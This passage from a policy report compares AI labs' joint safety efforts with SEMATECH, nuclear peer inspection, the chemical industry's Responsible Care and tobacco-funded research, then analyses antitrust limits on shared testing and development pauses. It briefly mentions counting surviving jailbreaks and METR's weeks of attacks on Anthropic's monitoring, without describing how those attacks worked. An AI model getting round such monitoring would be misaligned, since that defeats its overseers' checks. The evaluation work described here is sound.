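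SEMATECH based its members' dues only on their chip sales, so a closer equivalent would count only revenue from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic would still pay the maximum, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft probably would too because they sell AI through their cloud businesses. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and could argue that it sells very little AI. If it paid the $1 million minimum, the total would be $76 million, still about 25 times what the Forum receives.

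The maximum is also out of date. American consumer prices are more than two and a half times what they were in 1988, so $15 million then is worth roughly $40 million now. Six companies paying that much would contribute about $240 million. With no maximum, every $10 billion of AI revenue would bring in $100 million.

The Forum does not need this much for its current work, since it has no factory to equip. But the calculation suggests that cost is not what prevents the labs from doing more together. Dues of $15 million would be about 0.01% of the $131 billion Anthropic has on hand. The total of $90 million a year would be more than seven times the entire AI Safety Fund.

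Even a consortium on SEMATECH's scale could not pay for a frontier training run, so it would have to rely on the labs for access to their models.

### How far AI safety resembles chipmaking

The GAO drew eight lessons for future consortia from SEMATECH's first five years. Industry should lead a consortium and pay at least half the cost. The consortium should study the whole industry, including suppliers, and set realistic milestones before it receives public money. Members' senior executives should help set priorities. The consortium should improve relations with suppliers, choose projects that the whole industry can use, and consider giving small companies some access. The government should not assume that success will create many jobs, and should set criteria for ending its funding.

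Most of this would be good advice for an AI consortium, but industry leadership is more questionable. The GAO wanted the companies in charge because they knew their own manufacturing weaknesses and had a stake in correcting them. AI labs also know their own models best, but they can sometimes gain by leaving a weakness unfixed if fixing it would delay a launch and most of the harm would fall on others.

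Chipmakers could also measure progress more easily than AI labs can. One of SEMATECH's first priorities was to narrow the lines in a circuit from 0.80 to 0.25 microns, and anyone with the right instruments could check whether it had succeeded. AI labs can count how many known jailbreaks still work on a model, but not how many catastrophes they have prevented. Blind benchmarking might still be worth copying. Labs could submit anonymous figures on how long they take to fix a reported jailbreak, though with only six labs taking part, members might guess whose figures were whose.

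Japan gave SEMATECH's members a common opponent, and they could exclude Japanese companies without undermining their purpose. In 1988 they turned away the American subsidiary of a Japanese chipmaker. Competition from China has also brought AI labs together, as their cooperation against distillation shows. But the leading American labs are one another's closest competitors, so a foreign rival unites them only on some subjects. Excluding foreign companies also makes less sense for safety research. A dangerous model can do as much harm if a Chinese lab builds it, so a safety consortium should want Chinese labs to use its methods.

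SEMATECH's work with suppliers is the most promising part to copy. AI labs buy from some of the same chip and cloud companies and depend on the same few outside evaluators. A consortium could pay for more secure hardware or better monitoring software without any lab revealing how it trains its models. SecureBio's virology test, which the AI Safety Fund supported, already fits this pattern.

Paying evaluators is harder because money from the labs could compromise their independence. A consortium that funds suppliers also has to choose among them. Robert Graham, chief executive of an equipment company with no SEMATECH contracts, told the Los Angeles Times that SEMATECH was acting as a "kingmaker" and usually picked the biggest company.

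Public money was probably essential to SEMATECH. Clark McFadden, who chaired the session at which Moore spoke, doubted that the companies would have formed it without the government. Most of the industry had lost money in 1986. The leading AI labs could easily afford similar dues today, so the main benefit of public funding would be outside scrutiny. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had a non-voting seat on SEMATECH's board, and the GAO reviewed the consortium every year. Because of those reviews, the public can learn how many projects SEMATECH ran and how much of its factory stood idle, although SEMATECH kept some details of its spending secret on national security grounds. The Forum has released no comparable detail about its exchange of threat information.

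The difference in aims is the most serious problem for the comparison. SEMATECH's members wanted to make better chips at lower cost, so they had good reason to use whatever it discovered. An AI lab might not adopt a safety method that makes its model slower or more expensive to run.

This difference also weakens the best evidence in SEMATECH's favour. The only conclusion Flamm and Wang considered certain was that many members must have found SEMATECH worthwhile, because they kept paying after the subsidy ended. That was a fair test for a body meant to benefit the companies that paid for it. If AI labs kept paying for a safety consortium, it would show that they valued either its research or the goodwill it earned them, but not that anyone else was safer.

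## What do safety bodies in other industries show?

A safety body should be judged by whether accidents and harm to outsiders fall. Researchers can check this for nuclear power and chemicals because American companies in both industries must report their failures or emissions to the government. Reactors became much safer after the nuclear industry set up its own inspectorate, although the inspectorate was only partly responsible. The chemical industry's programme did not reduce its members' pollution and may have increased it. The tobacco industry's joint research body helped cigarette companies keep denying that their product was deadly.

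### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to obeying strict government rules. That December the utilities founded a non-profit, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the end of 1980 every American utility that ran or was building a nuclear plant had joined.

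The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, set up after the 2010 spill, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It drew on Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief, after Three Mile Island, that another accident at any one of them could ruin them all.

INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third of a typical team of 20 were permanent staff, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two more watching the plant at work, and another one or two writing up and reviewing its findings. INPO avoided checklists because they encourage people to tick boxes. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, 33 times the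 Frontier Model Forum's latest reported revenue.

Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 utility chief executives and told them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why in the meeting. A grade of 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given that grade since the late 1980s. Other companies sometimes lent staff to a struggling plant. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, as saying he always knew what was happening at the company's two reactors but was less sure about its coal plants.

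Poor grades also raised insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' mutual insurer, could see the grades and charged highly rated sites less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and none had ever tried. The insurer is similar to the mutual that Trout proposed for AI labs, but it covers damage to the plants and lost power, not harm to the public.

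The case that made INPO's reputation also shows the limits of peer pressure. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and arranged more inspections and meetings, but the company's response did not satisfy it. The plant shut down only when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered it to. INPO then helped to remove several top executives, who lost their jobs in 1988 after an INPO panel condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant.

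INPO did not publish its findings. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), the NRC's inspectors had to read INPO's report on their plant, but could not keep a copy or use it as a basis for regulatory action. INPO argued that publication would make utilities defensive and less candid. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar case for secrecy, but no regulator reads its members' warnings.

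Because of this secrecy, the public might not learn about safety problems that utilities already knew about. In February 1990, NRC staff were drafting a public notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants when they learned that INPO had already warned the industry, so they dropped the notice. The NRC dropped about 12 notices for this reason in two years, while issuing about 90 a year. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices regardless of what INPO had done.

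### How much safer did reactors become?

Emergency reactor shutdowns, known as scrams, are a useful measure of safety because each one puts great strain on the equipment and creates another occasion when a safety system might fail. In *Learning by Accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) studied unplanned outages, most of which begin with a scram, at 47 plants over 5,349 periods of operation between 1976 and 1991. The average period lasted 26 days before 1980 and 53 days from 1986 onwards.

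Simple averages can mislead because the risk of an outage depends partly on when a plant last refuelled and how long its last repairs took. David and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for both and estimated each plant's risk separately. They found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell substantially, but mostly after 1985 and mostly at plants where it had been high to begin with. Most of the other plants showed no significant improvement.

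We would expect this if INPO's grades worked, since they put the most pressure on the worst plants. But the NRC was concentrating on those plants too, and in the late 1980s it kept several of them shut for years. Some of the improvement may also have been chance, because an unusually bad record is often followed by a more ordinary one.

The data can't separate INPO's effect from the regulator's. All the utilities joined INPO within about a year, which left no non-members for comparison, and the NRC introduced its own reforms at the same time. For example, both bodies pushed for better training, and the number of full-scale control room simulators in the industry rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988. David and colleagues described the NRC as leading the whole effort.

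Changes in ownership may also have contributed to later progress. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies, whose prices were not regulated. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after these sales. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected several problems with the data and methods in this research and found a much smaller and less significant effect.

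The oil spill commission credited INPO with part of the industry's long-term improvement, including a sixfold fall in its measure of radiation accidents since the 1980s. But INPO's Jeff Place said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the utilities' teams "deserve the bulk of the credit". INPO probably helped, but the evidence supports only the combination of peer inspection and a strong regulator, because no American reactor has operated under INPO alone.

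### Responsible Care and toxic emissions

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. At the end of the decade, the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made all its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care.

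Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets and graded their own progress. The pollution code called for continuing reductions but set no minimum size, so a company could comply by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but it never did.

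*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked anyway. It followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the reports of toxic emissions that plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business. A plant that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty for its type.

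Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the programme, and once it began, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was modest, about a ninth of a standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement, and it was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own record. That comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left during the study.

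King and Lenox also compared the periods before and after the programme began. Non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster after it began, but members' emissions fell only about 2 points faster. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have turned public attention towards companies outside it. If so, it shielded its members from scrutiny by making them look legitimate. Possibly, more innocently, members reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were.

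Companies that expected to have trouble cutting pollution might also have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join but would not directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana. The method would fail if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, so the researchers ran statistical checks for that.

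Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of cuts. The exact figure is uncertain. In an earlier draft covering fewer plants, they found no average effect in most versions of their model and increases of 7% to 9% in a few.

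Responsible Care did better on accidents, at least at first. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, cited research showing that members had fewer accidents than comparable companies between 1988 and 2001. They applied a similar method to 1995 to 2010 and found no significant advantage. Either the gains came early or other companies had caught up.

The contrast between accidents and emissions makes economic sense because an explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mainly harm the neighbours. For the same reason, Askell and colleagues expected AI companies to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders. A joint body may therefore do more to stop AI agents from damaging the labs' own systems than to stop customers from using a model to harm other people.

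### What outside certification changed

In 1998 campaigners telephoned chemical plants in the programme and asked about safety policies that members were supposed to make public. Only 25% were willing and able to answer. In 2002 the association approved compulsory audits by outside firms. The audits began in 2005, and every member had to complete one by the end of 2007.

The audits made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same kind of comparison for 1,136 plants and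 found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

One likely reason is that companies only had to show auditors that they had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. They did not have to reach any particular level of emissions, as Vidovic and colleagues explained in a 2013 draft. Audits also had less to add by 2002, because the law already required 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

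This is a warning for AI labs, because the Frontier Model Forum's entry criteria also concern procedures. An auditor could certify that a lab has a risk framework and reviews its models before release, yet not learn whether any model is dangerous. METR's three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's monitoring were much closer to an INPO inspection, because they tested whether the safeguards worked.

### The tobacco industry's research committee

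In December 1953 the heads of America's leading cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and researchers had recently produced tumours in mice by painting their skin with cigarette tar. On the advice of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, the companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. They announced it in January 1954 with advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, promising to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

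The committee looked respectable because its scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a geneticist and a former president of the University of Michigan, and a board of scientists advised on grants. The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964 and operated until 1998, when the companies settled lawsuits brought by American states.

The historian Allan Brandt argued in *The Cigarette Century* (2007) that the committee's main purpose was public relations. Flatly rejecting the evidence would have made the companies look irresponsible, so they called for more research. Much of the money went to basic questions about cancer, such as the role of heredity, which could not settle whether cigarettes caused it. Some of this was good science, but as long as it continued, the companies could say the question was still open. An executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson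 wrote "doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

*What Scientists Funded by the Tobacco Industry Believe About the Hazards of Cigarette Smoking* (Cummings et al., 1991) reports a survey of 77 scientists with grants from the Council for Tobacco Research. More than 90% of them agreed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases. Their opinions did the tobacco companies little harm, because most of them were not studying the dangers of smoking for the council.

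In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the tobacco companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking, and that their joint research body had been part of the scheme. Industry lawyers had picked some of the body's "special projects", partly to find evidence and expert witnesses for use in court. Kessler also described a "gentlemen's agreement" among the companies to avoid certain biological research in their own laboratories. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

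Unlike the cigarette companies, AI labs say publicly that their products could be extremely dangerous. Some of the research they pay for, such as SecureBio's virology test, could also count against them. The tobacco case is more relevant to how a joint body chooses its research questions. If the labs paid only for research that could never justify delaying a model, the programme would protect their products even if every grant were sound.

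### Five conditions, and which ones the labs meet

| Condition | Nuclear power | Responsible Care | Tobacco committee | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Bad grades before peers, higher premiums, and fines or closure by the NRC | Expulsion, which the association never used | None for harming smokers | No known penalty from the Forum for an unsafe release |
| Outside inspection | Peers and the NRC | None at first, then audits of management systems | None | At some labs, on terms each lab accepts |
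| A regulator in reserve | Yes, with power to close a plant | For pollution laws, but not for the codes | Very little | No American agency that licenses models |
| Shared loss from one member's accident | Very large | Large after Bhopal, small for routine emissions | The shared threat was the evidence itself | Probably large for a catastrophe, small for ordinary faults |
| Control over what is published | INPO, but the NRC can read its reports | The law makes emissions public | The companies and their lawyers | Evaluators publish, but labs can remove evidence |

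The labs come closest to meeting the condition of a shared loss, but a shared loss does not guarantee good behaviour. Companies that share a reputation can protect it by reducing the harm they cause or by hiding that harm. King and Lenox pointed out that a union of fishermen cannot solve overfishing by improving its image, because its members need the fish. A trade association, however, can sometimes protect its members just by changing what the public thinks. The tobacco companies shared a large potential loss, which gave them a reason to work together to deceive people.

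Harm is harder to hide when outsiders can measure it themselves. The law required chemical plants to report their emissions whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, which is how we know the programme disappointed. Researchers have no comparable public record of dangerous behaviour by AI systems inside the labs, and even METR had to rely partly on what the companies disclosed.

The labs partly meet the condition of outside inspection, but they can limit or end their evaluators' access, whereas a utility that refused INPO's inspectors would have risked its insurance. The labs also keep some control over publication. INPO kept far more from the public than METR does, but a regulator with the power to act could read INPO's findings.

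The labs are furthest from meeting the conditions on sanctions and a regulator. King and Lenox concluded that informed outsiders may need to impose the penalties, because a trade association is poorly placed to punish its own members and antitrust law often limits its power to do so. They quoted Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which describes King's later conclusions, adds that campaign groups can sometimes apply the pressure instead. A government agency also oversees the financial industry's self-regulator, the model for the standards body that three labs are planning.

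A body that sets safety standards should also be separate from lobbying. The oil spill commission found that the American Petroleum Institute (API) wrote the industry's safety standards while campaigning against stricter government rules. An industry representative told the commission that the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. The commission therefore wanted any new safety institute to be separate from the API. The Forum's policy against lobbying is a point in its favour, although its members lobby for themselves.

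### Inspecting a competitor

Unlike AI labs, INPO's members also seldom competed for the same customers, which made cooperation easier. In INPO's early decades, most utilities sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by regulators. An engineer from one utility could spend two weeks inside another's plant without taking business from it. The plants also used a small number of well-known designs, so they had fewer secrets to protect.

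When the oil spill commission considered an INPO for oil, Michael Bromwich, the head of the federal offshore drilling agency, warned that companies might not want inspectors to see their proprietary technology. This would be a greater problem for AI labs. Using METR avoids this problem, but the labs lose a useful part of INPO's inspections, which spread better practice because visiting inspectors took good ideas home.

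A body like INPO can survive competition. INPO did so when about half of America's reactors passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets, and neither Hausman nor Lei and Tsai reported that safety got worse. But competition usually rewards power companies for keeping their reactors running without breakdowns, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. An AI lab is more likely to face the opposite incentive, because it can often earn money sooner by releasing a model before the tests are finished.

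## Does antitrust law block joint safety work?

AI labs worry about antitrust law when they discuss working together on safety. Most joint research looks lawful, but a contract between labs to stop developing models, even briefly, could well be illegal unless a statute required or protected it. Antitrust law also limits how far a trade association can punish its members.

### What Section 1 forbids

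Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove that companies made an agreement and that it unreasonably restricted competition. A company that decides on its own to release fewer products does not break Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same.

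Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their motives or effects. Agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output normally fall under this rule, because they so rarely help customers that a full inquiry isn't worthwhile. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition in a particular market. The companies can then point to its benefits to competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can try to show that the companies could have achieved the same benefits with less harm.

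Safety is an awkward defence under either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault" on antitrust policy. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers can make claims that outsiders can check, quotes that description.

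A lab could still argue that safety work improves its product, since customers prefer a model that doesn't leak their data. It is much less clear that a court could count the benefit to people who never use the product, yet the strongest reason for joint safety work is to prevent catastrophes that would hurt those people.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and a private plaintiff who wins normally collects three times the loss. Private plaintiffs bring most American antitrust suits, so the labs would face some risk even if both federal agencies approved of their joint work.

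### From shared tests to shared prices

The table sorts the main kinds of cooperation by legal risk. It largely follows Felstead, but the rating for standards also reflects other experts' warnings.

| What the labs do together | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test each other's public models, report incidents, or build models for use in evaluations | Low | Each lab still decides what to sell and when |
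| Write technical standards | Low to moderate | Standards help customers compare products, but large labs could write rules that newcomers can't afford to meet |
| Test unreleased models or share confidential safety research | Uncertain | Testers may learn a competitor's plans |
| Exchange release dates, planned prices or customer data | High | Competitors can use the information to coordinate without a formal agreement |
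| Agree to pause development | Very high | The agreement directly limits what the labs produce |

An agreement on prices would be even more clearly illegal than a pause. Two labs could not agree on a minimum price for their safest models, even if they spent the extra income on safety research. They also could not divide customers between them, with one lab serving businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work. But labs don't need to do either to make AI safer, so they can avoid this legal risk.

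Unreleased models raise a harder antitrust question because testing them also reveals commercially sensitive information. A researcher who receives a competitor's model for testing learns how capable it is and can guess that a launch is near. Felstead wrote in Lawfare in March 2026 that such cooperation may face greater legal uncertainty than work on public models. The labs could reduce the risk by keeping test results away from anyone who sets prices or plans products. They could also use an outside evaluator such as METR, which already keeps each company's secrets from the others.

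### Four ways to arrange a pause

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026), Felstead warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested. Much depends on how the labs arrange it. In 2025, Felstead had assessed all four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which a failed test at one lab leads the others to stop comparable work.

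In the voluntary version, the labs promise nothing and only public pressure pushes them to stop. Felstead saw little legal risk in this. Section 1 requires an agreement, and courts have refused to find one when rivals merely copy each other without communicating. OpenAI's unilateral training pauses this year fit this version.

A case involving four carmakers supports Felstead's view. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated them after they accepted California's limits on exhaust emissions, which were stricter than those the federal government was planning. It closed the investigation because the carmakers had never made an agreement with each other, but they had still faced a federal investigation for committing to lower emissions.

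A lab that pauses on its own is legally safe, but such pauses are fragile because each lab may fear that its rivals will carry on. Anything the labs do to reassure one another, such as promising to stop if the others stop, brings them closer to an agreement that Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers.

A pausing contract would give them that reassurance. The labs would hire a third party to run the tests and bind themselves to stop when any of their models failed. Felstead saw a considerable risk that a court would treat this as a limit on output and condemn it per se. Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to a type of agreement they have little experience with, so the labs would have some hope of a full hearing.

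In the version with a common auditor, each lab signs a separate contract with the same outside body, promising to pause if the auditor reports that its own model or another lab's has failed. Felstead warned that this could work like a joint limit on output, since one company's failure would hold back another's product. Separate contracts would not necessarily protect the labs, because a court can infer a common agreement when rivals sign matching terms and each knows the others will too.

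Felstead thought an independent auditor using objective tests could still give the labs a plausible argument for the rule of reason. The argument draws on sport, where competitors must agree on some rules to have a game to sell. That is why the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to American college football in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The comparison is a stretch for AI, since a lab can sell a model without any agreement with its rivals. The labs could also get a full hearing under the rule of reason and still lose. The colleges did, because the Court found that their joint limits on televised games harmed competition.

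The last version is a pause required by law. Felstead had no doubt that labs could obey such a law without violating antitrust rules. This version is the safest for the labs and would also bind companies that didn't want to take part, but it needs a legislature or regulator willing to act.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem because it commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

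Felstead argued that if OpenAI simply stopped competing, it would be acting alone and would probably not break Section 1. But if it offered to assist a rival and the rival accepted, the two could have an agreement under which one of them leaves the market, which a court might treat as an illegal limit on output. Felstead said only that OpenAI's promise could raise antitrust issues, because so much depends on terms that nobody has written.

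The promise may be easiest to carry out as a full merger. Merger law has its own test, and companies normally notify the government of large deals before completing them, so OpenAI would at least learn in advance whether the government objected. The government could easily object, since the deal would combine two of the few companies at the frontier.

### What the research act protects

Congress has already reduced the antitrust risk of joint research. The 1984 law that encouraged SEMATECH's members to talk more freely is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which also covers joint production and standards bodies. The act guarantees that courts will judge joint ventures' research under the rule of reason, and it reduces the damages the ventures can face, but it doesn't make them immune from antitrust law.

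Members of a joint venture can limit the damages they might owe by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC. Suppose a court found that an illegal arrangement had cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, a total of $240 million. The labs would ordinarily owe three times that, or $720 million. If they had notified the agencies and acted within the terms of the notification, they would owe only the $240 million. A venture that won its case might also recover its legal fees.

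The act covers experiments, testing, and the exchange and analysis of research information. Felstead thought it would probably protect labs that designed tests together or shared technical benchmarks. However, the act guarantees the rule of reason only to people making or carrying out a contract, so informal cooperation between researchers at different labs may not qualify.

The act does not protect exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing that the venture doesn't reasonably need. It also doesn't cover agreements that divide markets or restrict how members supply their products. Felstead concluded that a development pause might therefore fall outside the act. A pause would not automatically be illegal, but the labs would lose the act's guarantee of a full hearing and its cap on damages.

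The act also excludes most agreements that restrict or require other research by members. This would be a problem for a consortium that tried to make each lab maintain its own safety spending. A court might well uphold that requirement under the rule of reason, since it would increase research, but the act would not guarantee that.

Felstead suggested amending the act to cover pauses that respond to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability. Each pause would have to end after a set time, and the labs would have to agree on it through a transparent process that others could review.

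### The missing guidelines

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued joint guidelines on collaboration among competitors. These included "safety zones", in which the agencies would presume that a collaboration was lawful. One zone covered partners with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024.

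The labs may have lost less than this suggests, because a project involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have been hard to fit into either zone, with so few comparable rivals outside it. But the guidelines also explained how the agencies would analyse collaborations outside the zones, and companies' lawyers had relied on that guidance for more than two decades.

In July 2026 the agencies were still working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts, including former senior enforcers, what the new version should contain. Several wanted safe harbours back. One expert cited a 1996 policy statement on exchanging information in health care. Lawyers in many other industries had used it for nearly three decades before the agencies dropped it too.

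Labs can ask the Justice Department about a specific plan through its business review procedure. The department normally replies that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. According to Felstead, no frontier lab had asked by late 2025, possibly because a refusal to say would leave the lab worse off than before. Even a favourable letter states only the department's present intention, and customers or rivals can still sue.

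A broader exemption would need legislation. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute used it as a model for a draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, which would protect exchanges of information or assistance aimed at preventing, investigating or reducing risks from frontier models. The government could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead supported the proposal. The draft's wording fits warnings and joint tests well, but a promise to stop training probably does not count as "information or assistance".

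The labs may also be able to work together without a new law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims for carrying out those agreements. The labs would need the support of an administration that has so far been suspicious of their request.

### The waiver request

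On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that frontier labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". He admitted that some of this would be legally difficult. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he asked the government to mediate or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

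Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, then confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes this as work on steps to address safety problems.

Amodei and Altman may disagree less than it seems. Altman was talking about beginning work that would give the public confidence in AI safety, much of which the labs can probably do under existing law. Amodei's plan also included limits on progress, which are much riskier legally. A waiver from an enforcement agency might not have given Amodei what he wanted, because an agency can promise not to sue but can't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

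The government's first reactions were hostile. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson thought everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Ferguson said they wanted barriers against new competitors, but stressed that this was a personal opinion. President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation.

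In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" is business slang for building a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. The exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations that Amodei had publicly requested.

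The administration has been friendlier to other forms of safety work. Amodei wrote in November that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, encouraged the industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. But a voluntary accord does not change the Sherman Act.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the conduct.

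The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, as Stan explained. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent.

The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies are inventing the dangers. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the Associated Press that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs also do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. American courts generally protect joint lobbying, even for laws that would reduce competition, so the companies may argue that their leaders were lobbying.

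The plaintiffs have two difficulties. First, four executives can say that AI should develop more slowly without agreeing on who will delay what, and Amodei's essay described coordination as a future step. Second, the subscribers would have to show that they lost something, which means comparing the models they got with better ones that might have existed. Lehane's confirmation that the labs had worked together for several weeks may be more damaging to the labs. They have a good defence if they were only comparing safety tests, but a much weaker one if they discussed release schedules.

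Stan and the Associated Press published their reports within two days of the filing, before any judge had ruled on the claims. If the case gets past the early stages, the plaintiffs can demand the labs' internal messages. Handing them over would be expensive and embarrassing for the labs even if they eventually won.

### What antitrust experts want

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needs special legal protection. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several recommended business review letters, and one stressed that replies should be prompt. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing that explicit coordination would otherwise lead down a slippery slope.

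The Chamber did not say how many people replied, so the survey is more useful for their reasoning than as a measure of opinion. One respondent wrote that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that if agencies could weigh safety against lost competition, companies would soon ask them to weigh other social goals too, and doubted that the decision in the engineers' case allows such weighing. If it does not, guidance can confirm that joint research is lawful, but it can't do much for a pause that mainly benefits people outside the market.

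A respondent who opposed any exemption argued that governments should regulate AI before harm occurs, because the major developers had shown that they would not put safety first voluntarily. Regulation would avoid the antitrust problem, since companies can comply with a law without making agreements with each other.

### European law

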